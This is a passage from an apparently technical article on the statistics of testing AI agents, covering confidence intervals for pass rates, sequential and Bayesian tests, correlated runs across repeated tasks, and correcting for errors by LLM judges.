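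A small pilot can replace the guess. The analyst uses part of α for a rough interval from the pilot, then computes n for the least favourable p in that interval. Budde and colleagues consider this two-step approach sound.

### Coverage

The coverage of a method is the probability that its interval contains p, for a given p and n. An analyst can calculate it without simulation by finding the interval for each possible count of passes from 0 to n, then adding the binomial probabilities of the counts whose intervals contain p.

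The textbook interval, also called the Wald interval, is p̂ ± z√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n). It treats the pass rate as normally distributed. Brown, Cai and DasGupta (2001), in *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion*, showed that its coverage jumps up and down as n grows, rather than improving steadily. When the true probability is 0.005, the coverage of the 95 per cent interval is 94.5 per cent at 591 runs but 79.2 per cent at 592.

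The drop comes from a single outcome, exactly one failure. Suppose an agent's failure probability f is 0.005. If exactly one run fails, the textbook interval for f ends just above 0.005 with 591 runs and just below it with 592. From 592 runs onward, the interval therefore misses the true value whenever there is exactly one failure. At 592 runs, this happens with a probability of about 15 per cent. These misses are dangerous because they make the agent look safer than it is.

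The problem also occurs at moderate probabilities. With p at 0.5, Brown and colleagues calculated a coverage of 95.1 per cent for 17 runs and 91.9 per cent for 40. They also collected the conditions under which 11 popular textbooks allow the interval, and found that these do not guarantee good coverage. One such condition is that the expected numbers of passes and failures are each at least 5 or 10. The case with 40 runs easily meets it, with 20 of each expected.

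Two other intervals are much better but still not sound. The Wilson interval calculates the standard deviation from each candidate value of p rather than from the observed pass rate. The Agresti–Coull interval, at 95 per cent confidence, adds roughly two passes and two failures to the data and then applies the textbook formula. Neither shrinks to zero width when every run passes. Both reach the stated confidence level on average over all values of p, but fall below it for some values.

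For the Wilson interval, one such value is p = 0.9992, or 8 failures in 10,000 runs. If a team makes 200 runs and sees one failure, the interval ends at about 0.9991, just below the true value. The interval contains p only if the team sees no failures, which has a probability of 0.9992²⁰⁰, or about 85 per cent. This miss is far less serious than those of the textbook interval, because it is off by less than one run in 10,000 and makes the agent look slightly worse than it is.

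Specialists have had to revise their lists of sound methods. Meggendorfer and two colleagues included the Wilson interval with continuity correction among the methods that reach the stated confidence level for every p. In the paper by Budde and colleagues, the same three researchers and two others classify it as unsound because its coverage falls slightly short at high confidence levels when p is close to 0 or 1.

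### What the tools use

Budde and colleagues compared the default methods of eleven statistical model checkers. Eight could compute an interval for a probability from a fixed number of runs. Five of these used a sound method, but three of the five used the Okamoto bound, which gives wider intervals than necessary. PRISM's default was an unsound interval based on Student's t-distribution.

Ten tools let the user set the half-width and then calculated the number of runs. Only two were sound in this setting, and both used the Okamoto bound. Other methods can need fewer runs. UPPAAL, a model checker for systems with timing constraints, recomputes the Clopper–Pearson interval during sampling and stops once it is narrow enough. Its documentation, *Confidence Intervals*, gives a maximum of 411 runs for ε = 0.05 at 95 per cent confidence, compared with 738 under the Okamoto bound. According to Budde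 and colleagues, stopping once the interval is narrow enough destroys the guarantee, even though the Clopper–Pearson interval is sound for a fixed n.

The comparison covers the tools' default methods, and some of the tools offer others. Someone who reads "95 per cent confidence" in a tool's output therefore needs to know which method produced the interval and whether the number of runs was fixed in advance. A team testing agents can export its pass and fail counts and compute the interval separately, so changing the method takes one line of code.

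### When an approximate interval is enough

Many statisticians, including Brown and colleagues, want the coverage to be close to the stated level but accept that it sometimes falls below. Brown and colleagues recommend the Wilson interval or the similar Jeffreys interval for up to 40 runs, and the Agresti–Coull interval for more. They consider Clopper–Pearson, which Thulin reports as common in the literature, too conservative because its coverage is often well above the stated level, which makes the interval wider than necessary. In statistical model checking, *Efficient Parallel Statistical Model Checking of Biochemical Networks* (2009) adopts the Wilson interval because it has good coverage with few runs and probabilities near 0 or 1.

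However, Thulin notes that some regulators require exact intervals, whose coverage never falls below the stated level. The binomial distribution is also unusually well suited to exact calculation, because the number of passes in independent runs follows it, so the result doesn't suffer from a poor model of the data.

For most tests of agents, choosing an exact interval over an approximate one adds very few runs. In Thulin's expression for the width of the interval, exactness adds roughly 1/n for n runs. For 190 passes in 200 runs, the Clopper–Pearson interval is 0.066 wide and the Wilson interval 0.062. For a given half-width ε, Clopper–Pearson needs about 1/ε more runs than the textbook formula gives. With ε = 0.01 and p = 0.5, it needs 9,701 runs instead of 9,604. Abandoning the Okamoto bound saves many more runs than giving up soundness does.

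With 20 or 30 runs the difference in length is noticeable, and a developer comparing drafts of an agent's instructions may reasonably prefer the shorter interval. A wrong interval does little harm at that stage, since the developer will soon run another test. Good average coverage is a weaker argument for the shorter interval when the shop decides whether the agent goes live. The average is over all values of p from 0 to 1, but an agent that is nearly ready should have a p near 1, where the approximations are least reliable. The shop will probably have several hundred runs by then, so it can use Clopper–Pearson and get an interval that is only slightly longer.

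### Costs, step counts and other quantities

The shop may also want to estimate the mean number of steps per case or the mean cost of a run. Hoeffding's inequality extends the Okamoto bound to such means. If every run gives a value between a and b, the half-width for a given n is (b − a) times the half-width for a probability. With step counts from 1 to 40, 738 runs are enough to estimate the mean to within about 2 steps.

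The method depends on knowing a and b. Budde and colleagues illustrate this with a system that yields 1,000 with probability 1/1,000 and otherwise 0, so the mean is 1. An agent that very occasionally gets stuck in an expensive loop has costs like this. A sample of 500 runs has a 61 per cent chance of never including the large value. The usual interval for a mean, which relies on a normal approximation, then shrinks to the single point 0 and misses the true mean. Its coverage was only about 39 per cent, compared with the stated 95 per cent.

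On more ordinary systems, the same interval's coverage was much closer to the stated 95 per cent. Budde and colleagues tested it on 44 cases from a standard collection of models. For each case, they drew 5,000 samples of 1,000 runs each. Average coverage was 94.6 per cent and the lowest was 90.8 per cent. In 10 of the 44 cases, the shortfall was too large to be due to chance.

A mean can hide what the shop most wants to know, such as how long the slowest tenth of cases take. The Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality (DKW) gives a bound on the whole distribution. Let F(x) be the probability that a run's value is at most x, and F̂(x) the share of sampled runs for which it is. The inequality is

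P(|F̂(x) − F(x)| > Δ for at least one x) ≤ 2e^(−2nΔ²).

The right side is the same as in the two-sided Okamoto bound, so the 738 runs that suffice to estimate one probability to within 0.05 also suffice to estimate F(x) to within 0.05 for all values of x at once. Budde, Hartmanns and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Model Checking Beyond Means*, use this band to bound quantiles and tail averages, and they point out that all such bounds hold together at the stated confidence level. An analyst who computes several bounds therefore doesn't need a higher confidence level for each.

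Suppose the shop has 1,000 runs and wants the 90 per cent quantile of their cost, the smallest amount that covers at least 90 per cent of all runs. At 95 per cent confidence, Δ is about 0.043, so the quantile lies between the costs at which the observed share of runs reaches 0.857 and 0.943. To find these two limits, the analyst sorts the runs from cheapest to most expensive and reads off the costs of runs 858 and 943. This method requires no assumption about the shape of the distribution.

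Quantiles further out need more runs. For the 99 per cent quantile, 1,000 runs give no upper limit, because the band would have to reach an observed share of 1.033 and a share cannot exceed 1. An upper limit requires Δ to be 0.01 or less, which takes 18,445 runs. If the shop cares about only one amount, say 2 euros, it can do better by treating "this run cost at most 2 euros" as a property and computing a Clopper–Pearson interval for its probability.

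When a quantity takes only whole-number values, more runs may not narrow the estimate of a quantile to a single value. If the quantity is 1 in exactly half of all runs and 2 in the other half, the 50 per cent quantile is 1, but a sound upper limit will stay at 2 however many runs there are. Step counts can behave this way, although an uncertainty of one step seldom matters.

A tail average, also called conditional value-at-risk, is the mean of the most extreme part of a distribution. Budde and colleagues, who define it for the lowest values, estimated it for the lowest 30 per cent of outcomes in a coupon-collecting model with 17 billion states. With 100 runs, the estimate was 8.90 and the interval was 4.56 to 10.14. With 1,000 runs, the estimate was 8.71 and the interval narrowed to 7.28 to 9.21. They obtained only a lower limit for the overall mean, because the model has no known maximum.

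For costs and step counts, the shop worries about the highest values, and putting an upper limit on their average requires a known maximum. The DKW band for 1,000 runs allows for 4.3 per cent of all runs to be more expensive than any in the sample. These could make up almost half of the most expensive tenth, and without a maximum there is no limit on their cost. Step counts have a maximum of 40. If the 57 longest of the 1,000 runs average 32 steps, then in the worst case 4.3 per cent of all runs take 40 steps and another 5.7 per cent average 32, so the slowest tenth average at most about 35.4 steps. The shop can create a maximum for costs by capping the spending on each run, provided that the same cap applies after the agent goes live.

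## When can testing stop early?

The manager may not need all 1,000 runs to learn whether the refund agent meets θ. If the first 150 runs all pass, or half of the first 20 fail, the remaining runs will probably not change the answer. The analyst may then stop, but only if a rule chosen before the first run allows early stopping. Otherwise the stated error limits no longer hold.

### Two errors and the band between them

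A test of whether p is at least θ can reject an agent that meets the threshold or accept one that falls short. The analyst limits the probability of a wrong rejection to α and that of a wrong acceptance to β. The shop will usually worry more about wrong acceptances, because a wrongly accepted agent goes on to handle real refunds.

No test with a limited number of runs can keep both limits for every p. With θ = 0.95 and both limits at 5 per cent, it would have to accept an agent with p = 0.9501 at least 95 per cent of the time, and one with p = 0.9499 at most 5 per cent of the time. Over 1,000 runs, these two agents differ by only 0.2 passes on average. The indifference region solves this problem by exempting values of p close to θ. With δ = 0.02, the limit on α applies only if p is at least 0.97, and the limit on β only if p is at most 0.93.

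*On Hypothesis Testing for Statistical Model Checking* (Reijsbergen, de Boer et al., 2014) classifies tests by what goes wrong when p is close to θ. Some tests give the wrong answer too often, some give no answer, and others stay within their error limits and always reach an answer but may need an enormous number of runs.

### Wald's sequential test

The sequential probability ratio test (SPRT), which Wald published in *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses* (1945), belongs to the group that can give wrong answers near θ. Younes and Simmons brought it into statistical model checking. It compares the two ends of the indifference region by calculating how many times more probable the observed results are if p is 0.97 than if p is 0.93. After k passes and m failures, this ratio is

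R = (0.97/0.93)^k × (0.03/0.07)^m.

For α = β = 0.05, the test proceeds as follows.

1. Set R to 1.
2. Make one run. After a pass, multiply R by 0.97/0.93, or about 1.043. After a failure, multiply R by 0.03/0.07, or about 0.43.
3. Accept the agent if R is at least (1 − α)/β, which is 19. Reject it if R is at most α/(1 − β), which is 1/19.
4. Otherwise, return to step 2.

It takes 70 passes in a row to raise R from 1 to 19. Each failure cancels the effect of about 20 passes, so it adds about 20 to the number required.

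| Failures so far | Accept at this many passes | Reject at this many passes or fewer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70 | – |
| 1 | 91 | – |
| 2 | 111 | – |
| 3 | 131 | – |
| 4 | 151 | 10 |
| 5 | 171 | 30 |

Four failures at the very start lead to rejection, and so do four failures within the first 14 runs.

The analyst can check R after every run because the limits already allow for repeated checking. Every sequence of results that brings R to 19 for the first time is at least 19 times as probable under p = 0.97 as under p = 0.93. The probabilities of these sequences add up to at most 1 under p = 0.97, so they add up to at most 1/19 under p = 0.93. An agent with p = 0.93 therefore has at most a 5.3 per cent chance of ever being accepted. To keep that chance within 5 per cent, the analyst can use 20 and 1/20 as the limits, which raises the fewest passes needed for acceptance from 70 to 72.

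The test takes roughly 180 runs on average if p is 0.97, and roughly 150 if p is 0.93. A test with a fixed number of runs and the same error limits needs a little over 300. Reijsbergen and colleagues measured a similar saving in 1,000 repetitions with a threshold of 0.5, a true probability of 0.6 and δ = 0.1. The SPRT used 37 runs on average and the fixed-length test used 64, and each gave the right answer about 95 per cent of the time.

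Wald and Wolfowitz proved that when p is one of the two values being compared, no test with the same error probabilities needs fewer runs on average than the sequential probability ratio test. Zuliani, Platzer and Clarke (2010) point out in *Bayesian Statistical Model Checking with Application to Stateflow/Simulink Verification* that for other values of p, the average may be much larger than the number of runs in the best fixed-length test. In the refund example, the average is highest when p is about 0.953. With error limits of 5 per cent, it is roughly 270 runs, which is still fewer than the fixed-length test needs. With limits of 0.1 per cent, it is roughly 1,400 runs, compared with about 1,100 for the fixed-length test.

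Inside the indifference region, the error rate can be far higher than α and β. An agent with p = 0.94 misses the threshold of 0.95 but has about a 15 per cent chance of acceptance, and at p = 0.949 the chance is nearly 40 per cent. A manager who cannot tolerate this has to move the region. If θ is set to 0.97 with the same δ, the limit on β covers every agent with p of 0.95 or less.

The upper end of the region, θ + δ, must also be below 1, so for θ = 0.99, δ must be smaller than 0.01. In *Statistical Model Checking for Safety Critical Hybrid Systems*, Kim, Kim and Kim tested four methods on a model of a car's fuel control, using θ = 0.99 and δ = 0.03 in one setting. The other methods put p near 0.88, but the SPRT accepted the system in all five repetitions, after an average of 6 to 12 runs. They trace the error to the upper end of the region reaching 1, where a single failure has probability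 zero and the ratio breaks down.

### Tests that may answer "undecided"

*Error control for probabilistic model checking* (Younes, 2006) introduced a method that limits the probability of a wrong answer for every p by sometimes reporting "undecided". It applies two ratio tests to the same runs. For the refund agent, one test compares 0.97 with 0.95, and the other compares 0.95 with 0.93. The method accepts the agent if both tests favour the higher value, rejects it if both favour the lower one, and otherwise reports "undecided". It can accept an agent with p = 0.949 only if the test of 0.97 against 0.95 gives the wrong result, which has a probability of at most about 5 per cent. The drawback is that acceptance requires at least 142 passes instead of 70.

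Any sound interval can serve the same purpose if the analyst answers "unknown" whenever the interval contains θ, as Budde and colleagues suggest. The analyst then has to choose enough runs to make "unknown" unlikely. A formula in Reijsbergen and colleagues' paper gives about 1,500 runs for a 95 per cent chance of a definite answer whenever p is at least 0.02 away from 0.95. That is many more than the SPRT needs, because the interval method has to distinguish 0.93 from 0.95, while the SPRT only has to distinguish 0.93 from 0.97.

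### Looking at an ordinary interval after every run

Suppose an analyst computes the one-sided 95 per cent Clopper–Pearson lower bound after every run and approves the agent as soon as the bound exceeds 0.95. If the number of runs were fixed in advance, an agent whose true success rate p is exactly 0.95 would have at most a 5 per cent chance of approval. Checking after every run raises that chance above 5 per cent, because the agent can pass after 59 runs with no failures, after 93 with one, after 124 with two, and so on.

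| Run | Failures allowed | Chance that the analyst has approved the agent by then |
|---|---|---|
| 59 | 0 | 4.8% |
| 93 | 1 | 7.5% |
| 124 | 2 | 9.3% |
| 153 | 3 | 10.6% |

By run 153 the error probability is more than twice the stated 5 per cent. It keeps growing because, as Reijsbergen and colleagues explain, an ordinary interval excludes θ when the number of passes differs from its expected value by more than a fixed multiple of √n, where n is the number of runs. The typical difference is also proportional to √n, and over an unlimited number of runs chance alone will produce a large enough difference with probability 1. An analyst who keeps adding runs can therefore eventually appear to show that any borderline agent is better than θ.

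The guarantee also fails if testing stops once the Clopper–Pearson interval is narrow enough, as it does in UPPAAL, even though this rule does not use θ. Budde and colleagues calculated the rule's coverage for a half-width of 0.05 and a confidence level of 90 per cent, and found it falls below 90 per cent for some values of p. The interval's width depends on the observed pass rate, so the rule tends to stop testing when that rate happens to be unusually high or low.

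### Rules that allow repeated looks

The simplest remedy is to plan a few checks of the results and divide the permitted error among them. Suppose the shop has a threshold of 0.90 and plans to check after 200 runs and, if necessary, after 1,000. It uses a one-sided confidence level of 97.5 per cent each time, so the chance of a wrong approval is at most 2.5 per cent at each check and at most 5 per cent overall. If 190 of the first 200 runs pass, the lower confidence bound is 0.910, which is above the threshold, so the shop can stop without doing the other 800 runs.

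Budde and colleagues describe a correction by Frey for testers who want to check the results after every run. It uses a higher confidence level at each check, chosen so that the overall coverage is correct. Finding that level becomes very hard once the number of runs reaches somewhere between 100 and 1,000.

Reijsbergen and colleagues describe two tests that stay valid however long the analyst continues. Both use limits that grow faster than √n, so random variation is unlikely ever to cross them, but more slowly than n, so a real difference between p and θ eventually will. The Darling–Robbins test, one of the two, takes about 1,200 runs if p differs from θ by 0.1, about 170,000 if the difference is 0.01, and more than 22 million if it is 0.001.

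A confidence sequence extends this idea from one threshold to all values of p. It gives an interval after every run, and with a probability of at least 95 per cent, all of these intervals contain p. The argument about R above is enough to construct one. For each candidate value q, the analyst compares the probability of the observed results if p = q with their average probability over all values from 0 to 1. The interval consists of the values q for which the average is less than 20 times as large. After k passes and m failures, the condition is

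k! m! / (k + m + 1)! < 20 q^k (1 − q)^m.

The true p has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever failing this condition, for the same reason that R rarely reaches 19 when an agent has p = 0.93.

For 190 passes in 200 runs, this interval goes from 0.877 to 0.987. It is about two-thirds wider than the Clopper–Pearson interval, but the analyst may stop at any time and for any reason, including a good result or an exhausted budget. If every run passes, it takes 158 runs for the lower limit to exceed a threshold of 0.95. The SPRT needs only 70, but its error guarantee does not apply when p is between 0.93 and 0.95.

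### Bayesian checking

Bayesian methods treat the unknown p as if it were drawn from a probability distribution. The analyst states a prior, which describes how plausible each value of p is before testing, and updates it with the results to get the posterior. Zuliani and colleagues use Beta distributions as priors because the update is then simple. If the prior is Beta(a, b), then after k passes and m failures the posterior is Beta(a + k, b + m), with mean

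(a + k) / (a + b + k + m).

The uniform prior, Beta(1, 1), gives equal weight to all values from 0 to 1. After 190 passes and 10 failures, the posterior is Beta(191, 11), with a mean of about 0.946.

Jha and colleagues proposed a sequential test for the threshold question in 2009. It uses the Bayes factor, which is the probability of the results given that p is above θ, divided by their probability given that p is below θ. Both probabilities are averages weighted by the prior. The analyst accepts the agent when the factor exceeds a chosen number T, rejects it when the factor falls below 1/T, and otherwise makes another run. The test has no indifference region, and the number of runs grows as p approaches θ. In the fuel-control experiment, where p was about 0.89, Kim and colleagues used T = 100 and needed an average of 8 runs to accept at θ = 0.5, but about 3,900 to reach an answer at θ =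 0.9.

Zuliani and colleagues also estimate p itself. Their algorithm draws runs until an interval of a chosen width around the posterior mean contains a chosen share of the posterior probability. With a half-width of 0.05, a share of 99 per cent and a uniform prior, it stopped after 606 runs when the estimate was 0.36 and after 43 when it was 0.98. They compare these numbers with 8,477 runs under the Chernoff–Hoeffding bound and conclude that their method can be orders of magnitude faster. But the Okamoto formula gives 1,060 runs for the same half-width and confidence level, an eighth of their figure. This reduces the saving at an estimate of 0.98 from about 200-fold to about 25-fold.

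People usually object to Bayesian methods because the answer depends on the prior. Suppose a new version of the refund agent passes 170 of 200 runs, and the threshold is 0.90. Under a uniform prior, the posterior probability that its true pass rate p exceeds 0.90 is about 1 per cent. If an analyst instead starts from Beta(475, 25) because the previous version passed 475 of 500 runs, the probability is about 98 per cent. This prior gives the old version's runs more weight than the new version's, which is reasonable only if the two versions behave almost identically.

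According to Zuliani and colleagues, the probability of a wrong answer is at most 1/T whatever the prior. In their experiments, uniform and informative priors led to the same answer in all eight settings, and the informative priors needed fewer runs in most of them. However, they had concentrated the informative priors around the true probability, so the experiments do not show how a mistaken prior would affect the answer or the number of runs.

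The limit of 1/T also holds only on average over the prior, so the chance of wrongly accepting a particular agent can be much higher. With θ = 0.95, T = 100 and a uniform prior, the test accepts an agent after 35 passes in a row. An agent with p = 0.949 has a 16 per cent chance of passing its first 35 runs, even though 1/T is 1 per cent. The average stays low because most of the uniform prior's weight is on much worse agents, which would almost never pass 35 runs in a row. After 35 passes, the posterior probability that p exceeds 0.95 is still only 84 per cent, because the prior probability was only 5 per cent.

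Reijsbergen and colleagues therefore warn that the prior affects how often a Bayesian test is correct, as well as how long it takes. A developer who decides between drafts every day may accept this, since a good prior saves runs and the errors average out over many decisions. If the shop must justify a single decision to an auditor, it can report the result under several priors, or use the prior only to construct a confidence sequence, as the condition above does with a uniform prior. A poor prior would widen the intervals, but they would still contain p as often as stated.

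### Comparing two versions

A developer who changes the agent's instructions wants to know whether the new version is worse than the old one. There are now two unknown probabilities, p₁ for the old version and p₂ for the new one, and both pass rates vary by chance. If the developer makes n independent runs of each version and tests for a fall, the approximate number required is

n = (z₁ + z₂)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)².

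The value z₁ depends on α, here the probability of reporting a fall when there is none, and z₂ depends on the power, the probability of detecting a fall of the stated size. For α = 0.05 on one side and a power of 0.9, they are 1.645 and 1.282. To detect a fall from 95 to 90 per cent, the developer needs

n = 8.56 × (0.0475 + 0.09) / 0.0025 ≈ 470

runs per version, or about 940 in total. A fall from 95 to 94 per cent takes about 8,900 per version. With only 100 runs of each, the developer has less than a 40 per cent chance of noticing a fall from 95 to 90, so "no significant difference" would mean very little.

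Many of the runs are needed because p₁ is unknown. If the old version has run often enough to make its pass rate of 95 per cent practically certain, the developer needs only about 220 runs of the new version, according to Reijsbergen and colleagues' formula for a single sample.

The developer can also save runs by giving both versions the same tasks, one run each. Suppose 7 per cent of the tasks pass only with the old version and 2 per cent only with the new one. The pass rate still falls by five percentage points, but about 300 tasks are enough to detect the fall, because tasks that are easy or hard for both versions no longer add noise to the difference.

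Checking whether two versions' confidence intervals overlap, as many people do, can miss real differences between them. If the old version passes 190 of 200 runs and the new one passes 178, the Clopper–Pearson intervals are 0.910 to 0.976 and 0.838 to 0.930. These intervals overlap, but if the versions were equally good, the old one would lead by at least this much only about 1.3 per cent of the time.

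The formula assumes a fixed n and a single comparison. A developer who watches the two pass rates and stops when the gap looks convincing makes the same mistake as the analyst with the Clopper–Pearson bound. Testing many changes also makes false alarms more likely. If a developer tests 20 changes at α = 0.05, each against its own fresh runs of the old version, and none makes a difference, there is a 64 per cent chance that at least one will appear to have made the agent worse.

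## What if runs are related or verdicts are wrong?

The interval for 940 passes in 1,000 runs, 0.923 to 0.954, assumes that the runs are independent draws from the task distribution and that the checker marked every trace correctly. If either assumption is false, the formulas still return an interval, but it may miss p far more often than the confidence level allows.

### Dependent steps, independent runs

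Within a run, almost every step depends on earlier ones. If the refund agent misreads an order number in step 3, it may act on the wrong order until step 40. The binomial formulas still apply because they use one mark per run and require only that one run's mark carries no information about another's. Each step in the three-state Markov chain also depends on the one before, but the number of passes in 1,000 separate simulations follows the binomial distribution exactly.

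Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required*, argue that dependence within traces invalidates the usual bounds. They propose three layers of safeguards for an agent, which check its plan, the state of the world and its physical movements. The probability that a run is safe is then the probability that the first layer's condition holds, times that of the second given the first, times that of the third given both. They believe standard theory cannot estimate these probabilities because each step depends on the preceding context, the same instructions may lead to different plans, and layers that share one LLM may fail together.

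None of these reasons makes one run depend on another. The paper defines each safety condition as true or false of a whole run, so a thousand independent runs give a thousand independent verdicts on each condition. If the first condition holds in 960 runs and the second holds in 940 of those 960, the analyst can compute a Clopper–Pearson interval for 940 out of 960. Getting different plans from the same instructions is ordinary randomness, which is a problem only if the probabilities of the plans change over time. Counting the runs in which all three conditions hold already includes the effect of shared failures.

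The argument does apply to an analyst who treats the 40,000 steps of 1,000 runs as 40,000 observations, or who watches a single agent work for months without a reset. These observations are dependent, so the analyst needs other tools. Bensalem and colleagues suggest tools such as martingale bounds, which allow each observation to depend on earlier ones.

### Ten runs on each of 100 tasks

Runs often become dependent because they share a task. Realistic test cases take work to write, so a team may write 100 of them and run the agent ten times on each. Suppose the agent passes task i with probability pᵢ, and these probabilities average p over the task distribution. Two runs on the same task share the same pᵢ, so a pass in the first makes a pass in the second more likely. The intraclass correlation measures how strong this link is:

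ρ = σ² / (σ² + w).

Here σ² is the variance of pᵢ between tasks, and w is the average of the within-task variance, pᵢ(1 − pᵢ). ρ is 0 if the agent has the same chance of passing every task, and 1 if it always passes some tasks and always fails the others.

With N tasks and R runs on each, the pass rate has the variance

(σ² + w/R) / N.

If all the runs were independent, the variance would be (σ² + w)/(NR). Dividing the first expression by this one gives the design effect, 1 + (R − 1)ρ. For ten runs per task and ρ = 0.5, it is 5.5, so the 1,000 runs carry as much information about the task population as 1,000/5.5, or about 182, independent runs. The interval should be √5.5, or about 2.3, times as wide. Roughly, 171 passes in 182 runs give an interval from 0.89 to 0.97. The manager with θ = 0.90 could approve the agent based on the original interval but not this one.

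Repeating each task more often would hardly reduce the variance, because R appears only in its second term. With ρ = 0.5, 100 tasks give no more precision than 200 independent runs, however often the agent repeats them.

Running the agent once on each of 1,000 freshly drawn tasks makes the runs independent again. The tasks still differ in difficulty, but each is drawn anew, so one run's result doesn't help predict the next. The ordinary formulas then apply, and the analyst doesn't need to know ρ.

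Repeats are enough if the claim concerns only those 100 tasks, as when the shop reruns them after every change. The difficulty of each task is then fixed, so the variance is only w/(NR). With ρ = 0.5, this is half the value from the ordinary formula, so the ordinary interval is about 1.4 times as wide as necessary.

Often a new task costs more than another run. Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, derive the number of runs per task that gives the most precision for a given budget:

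R = √(w/σ² × cost of a new task / cost of a run).

With ρ = 0.5, the variance between tasks equals the variance between runs of the same task, so three runs per task are best if a new task costs nine times as much as a run.

To compute an interval from repeated runs, the analyst can treat the 100 per-task pass rates as the data. Evan Miller's *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) gives a general formula for the resulting standard errors, called clustered standard errors. The software library *evalci* (2026) instead repeatedly draws whole tasks at random, with all their runs, and measures how much the pass rate varies between draws. Neither method is strictly sound. For example, both return an interval of zero width if the agent passes every run. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025), Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova found that clustered standard errors also fail on small benchmarks, and that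 a Bayesian model with a separate success probability for each task does better.

A sound but wasteful alternative is to choose one run per task at random and apply Clopper–Pearson to those 100 marks. If 94 are passes, the interval is 0.874 to 0.978.

### How large is the correlation in practice?

Zhou and colleagues ran 16 models five times on each of 99 programming problems, with two prompts. The correlation between runs on the same problem ranged from 0.59 to 0.95, with a median of 0.744. Pooling the runs gave intervals about half as wide as they should have been for a claim about new problems, and about twice as wide as necessary for a claim about those 99. With correct intervals, 12 of the 15 pairs of models ranked next to each other were too close to separate. The models wrote each program in a single reply, at a setting with fairly little randomness, so these correlations may not carry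 over to agents.

Agents that use tools also show substantial correlations. In *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025) mostly used 64 runs per question and found correlations from 0.304 to 0.774 on GAIA, a benchmark whose questions can require several steps and tools. The lowest was for GPT-4o with web search on the 26 hardest questions, where its accuracy was 6.6 per cent. Even that correlation gives a design effect of about 20, so the 1,664 runs provide about as much information about other questions of this kind as 83 independent runs would.

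The paper's formula for the standard error nevertheless divides by the total number of runs, as if they were all independent. A later formula correctly separates the variance between tasks from the variance within them, and is the basis for the paper's advice to add new tasks rather than repeat old ones. In the paper's example, the variance between tasks is five times the variance within them, and spreading 400 runs over 100 tasks gives a standard error 68 per cent lower than spreading them over 10.

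Mustahsan and colleagues treat a correlation below 0.5 as a sign of poor reliability, and they attribute the low correlation to either an inconsistent agent or tasks of similar difficulty. The label can be misleading when tasks are similar in difficulty. For example, an agent that passes every task with probability 0.99 has a correlation of 0, but few users would call it unreliable.

When the software removes nearly all randomness from the model's output, repeated runs are almost identical. *GYROval* (2026), a test of cultural values in language models, ran each of 225 short scenarios 30 times. Treating the 6,750 runs as independent would have made the standard error about 5.5 times too small, since the factor for 30 identical runs is √30.

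Repeated runs show which tasks an agent handles unreliably. *AgentLens* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, repeated one configuration five times. Of 32 test points, 15 passed every time, one failed every time, and 16 gave mixed results. A single run per task would not have shown which results might change on a second attempt.

### Other links between runs

Runs on different tasks can be related too. An agent with a persistent memory may write a note in one run and act on it in the next. If nobody resets the test database, a refund from one run is still in the customer's account when the next run starts. *MM-ToolSandBox* (2026), a benchmark for agents that work with images and tools, prevents both problems by starting each repeated run with a fresh environment, simulated user and agent.

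If a cache returns a stored reply to an identical request, the two runs provide only one independent result. Zhou and colleagues list caching and gradual changes in the provider's service as threats to their results. They couldn't rule out either one, because they sent all the runs for each model and prompt as one batch and didn't know the order in which the provider processed them.

If the provider replaces the model halfway through testing, the overall pass rate describes neither version. Suppose the agent passes 98 per cent of the first 500 runs and 90 per cent of the last 500. The overall rate is 94 per cent, but the version now in use only just reaches the threshold. Recording the model version and time of every run, and comparing early runs with late ones, can reveal such a change. A temporary fault can produce a similar pattern, because every run may fail while the payment service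 is down for an hour. Later sections discuss changes after testing and the hidden causes shared by an attacker's repeated attempts.

Even a weak correlation matters if the groups are large. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) reports correlations of 0.082 to 0.155 between sessions of coding agents in the same software repository, depending on the behaviour measured. With 50 sessions per repository, a correlation of 0.082 gives a design effect of 5. A shop that generates 1,000 test conversations from 20 templates could have the same problem, because conversations from one template may fail for the same reason.

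### What a wrong verdict does to the count

A program can check the order of logged events without error, as long as the log is correct. Whether a message really told the customer about a refund is harder to decide, and the shop may leave it to an LLM judge, a model instructed to assess another system's output. Two numbers describe such a checker. Its sensitivity, Se, is the share of failed runs that it marks as failures, and its specificity, Sp, is the share of good runs that it marks as passes. The share of runs that it flags as failures is then

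r = Se × f + (1 − Sp) × (1 − f).

Suppose the true failure rate f is 0.1 per cent, the sensitivity is 90 per cent and the specificity is 99 per cent. The expected counts in 100,000 runs are as follows.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failed runs | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Good runs | 999 | 98,901 | 99,900 |
| Total | 1,089 | 98,911 | 100,000 |

The checker reports a failure rate of about 1.1 per cent, eleven times the true rate, and 92 per cent of its flags are false. More runs narrow the interval but don't correct the estimate. MagicSchool, which makes AI tools for education, had this problem with the LLM judges that monitor its product. *When Evaluators Cry Wolf* (2026) reports that real failures had become so rare that a false-positive rate of just 1 per cent produced far more false flags than real ones, overwhelming the analysts who reviewed them.

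With these error rates, the checker overstates f when f is below about 9 per cent and understates it when f is above that. A judge with low sensitivity can also make a bad agent look good.

When a requirement covers a whole workflow, the judge's small errors can add up within a run. Suppose the judge assesses ten messages separately and has a 1 per cent chance of wrongly rejecting each acceptable one. If these errors are independent, it wrongly flags about 9.6 per cent of runs in which all ten messages are acceptable.

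A judge may also grade the same trace differently on different occasions. *MM-ToolSandBox* reports that when its judge graded a fixed set of traces three times, the agents' success rates varied with a standard deviation of just under one percentage point. Averaging repeated judgements reduces this variation, but does not correct a mistake the judge makes every time.

### Correcting the count with human labels

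If Se and Sp are known, the analyst can solve the equation for f:

f = (r + Sp − 1) / (Se + Sp − 1).

Epidemiologists call this the Rogan–Gladen estimator, from a 1978 paper on screening tests. For the counts in the table, it gives (0.01089 − 0.01)/0.89, which is 0.1 per cent.

In practice, people have to label a sample of runs to estimate Se and Sp, and the uncertainty of these estimates belongs in the interval. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give a variance with one term for each source. Written for failure rates, it is approximately

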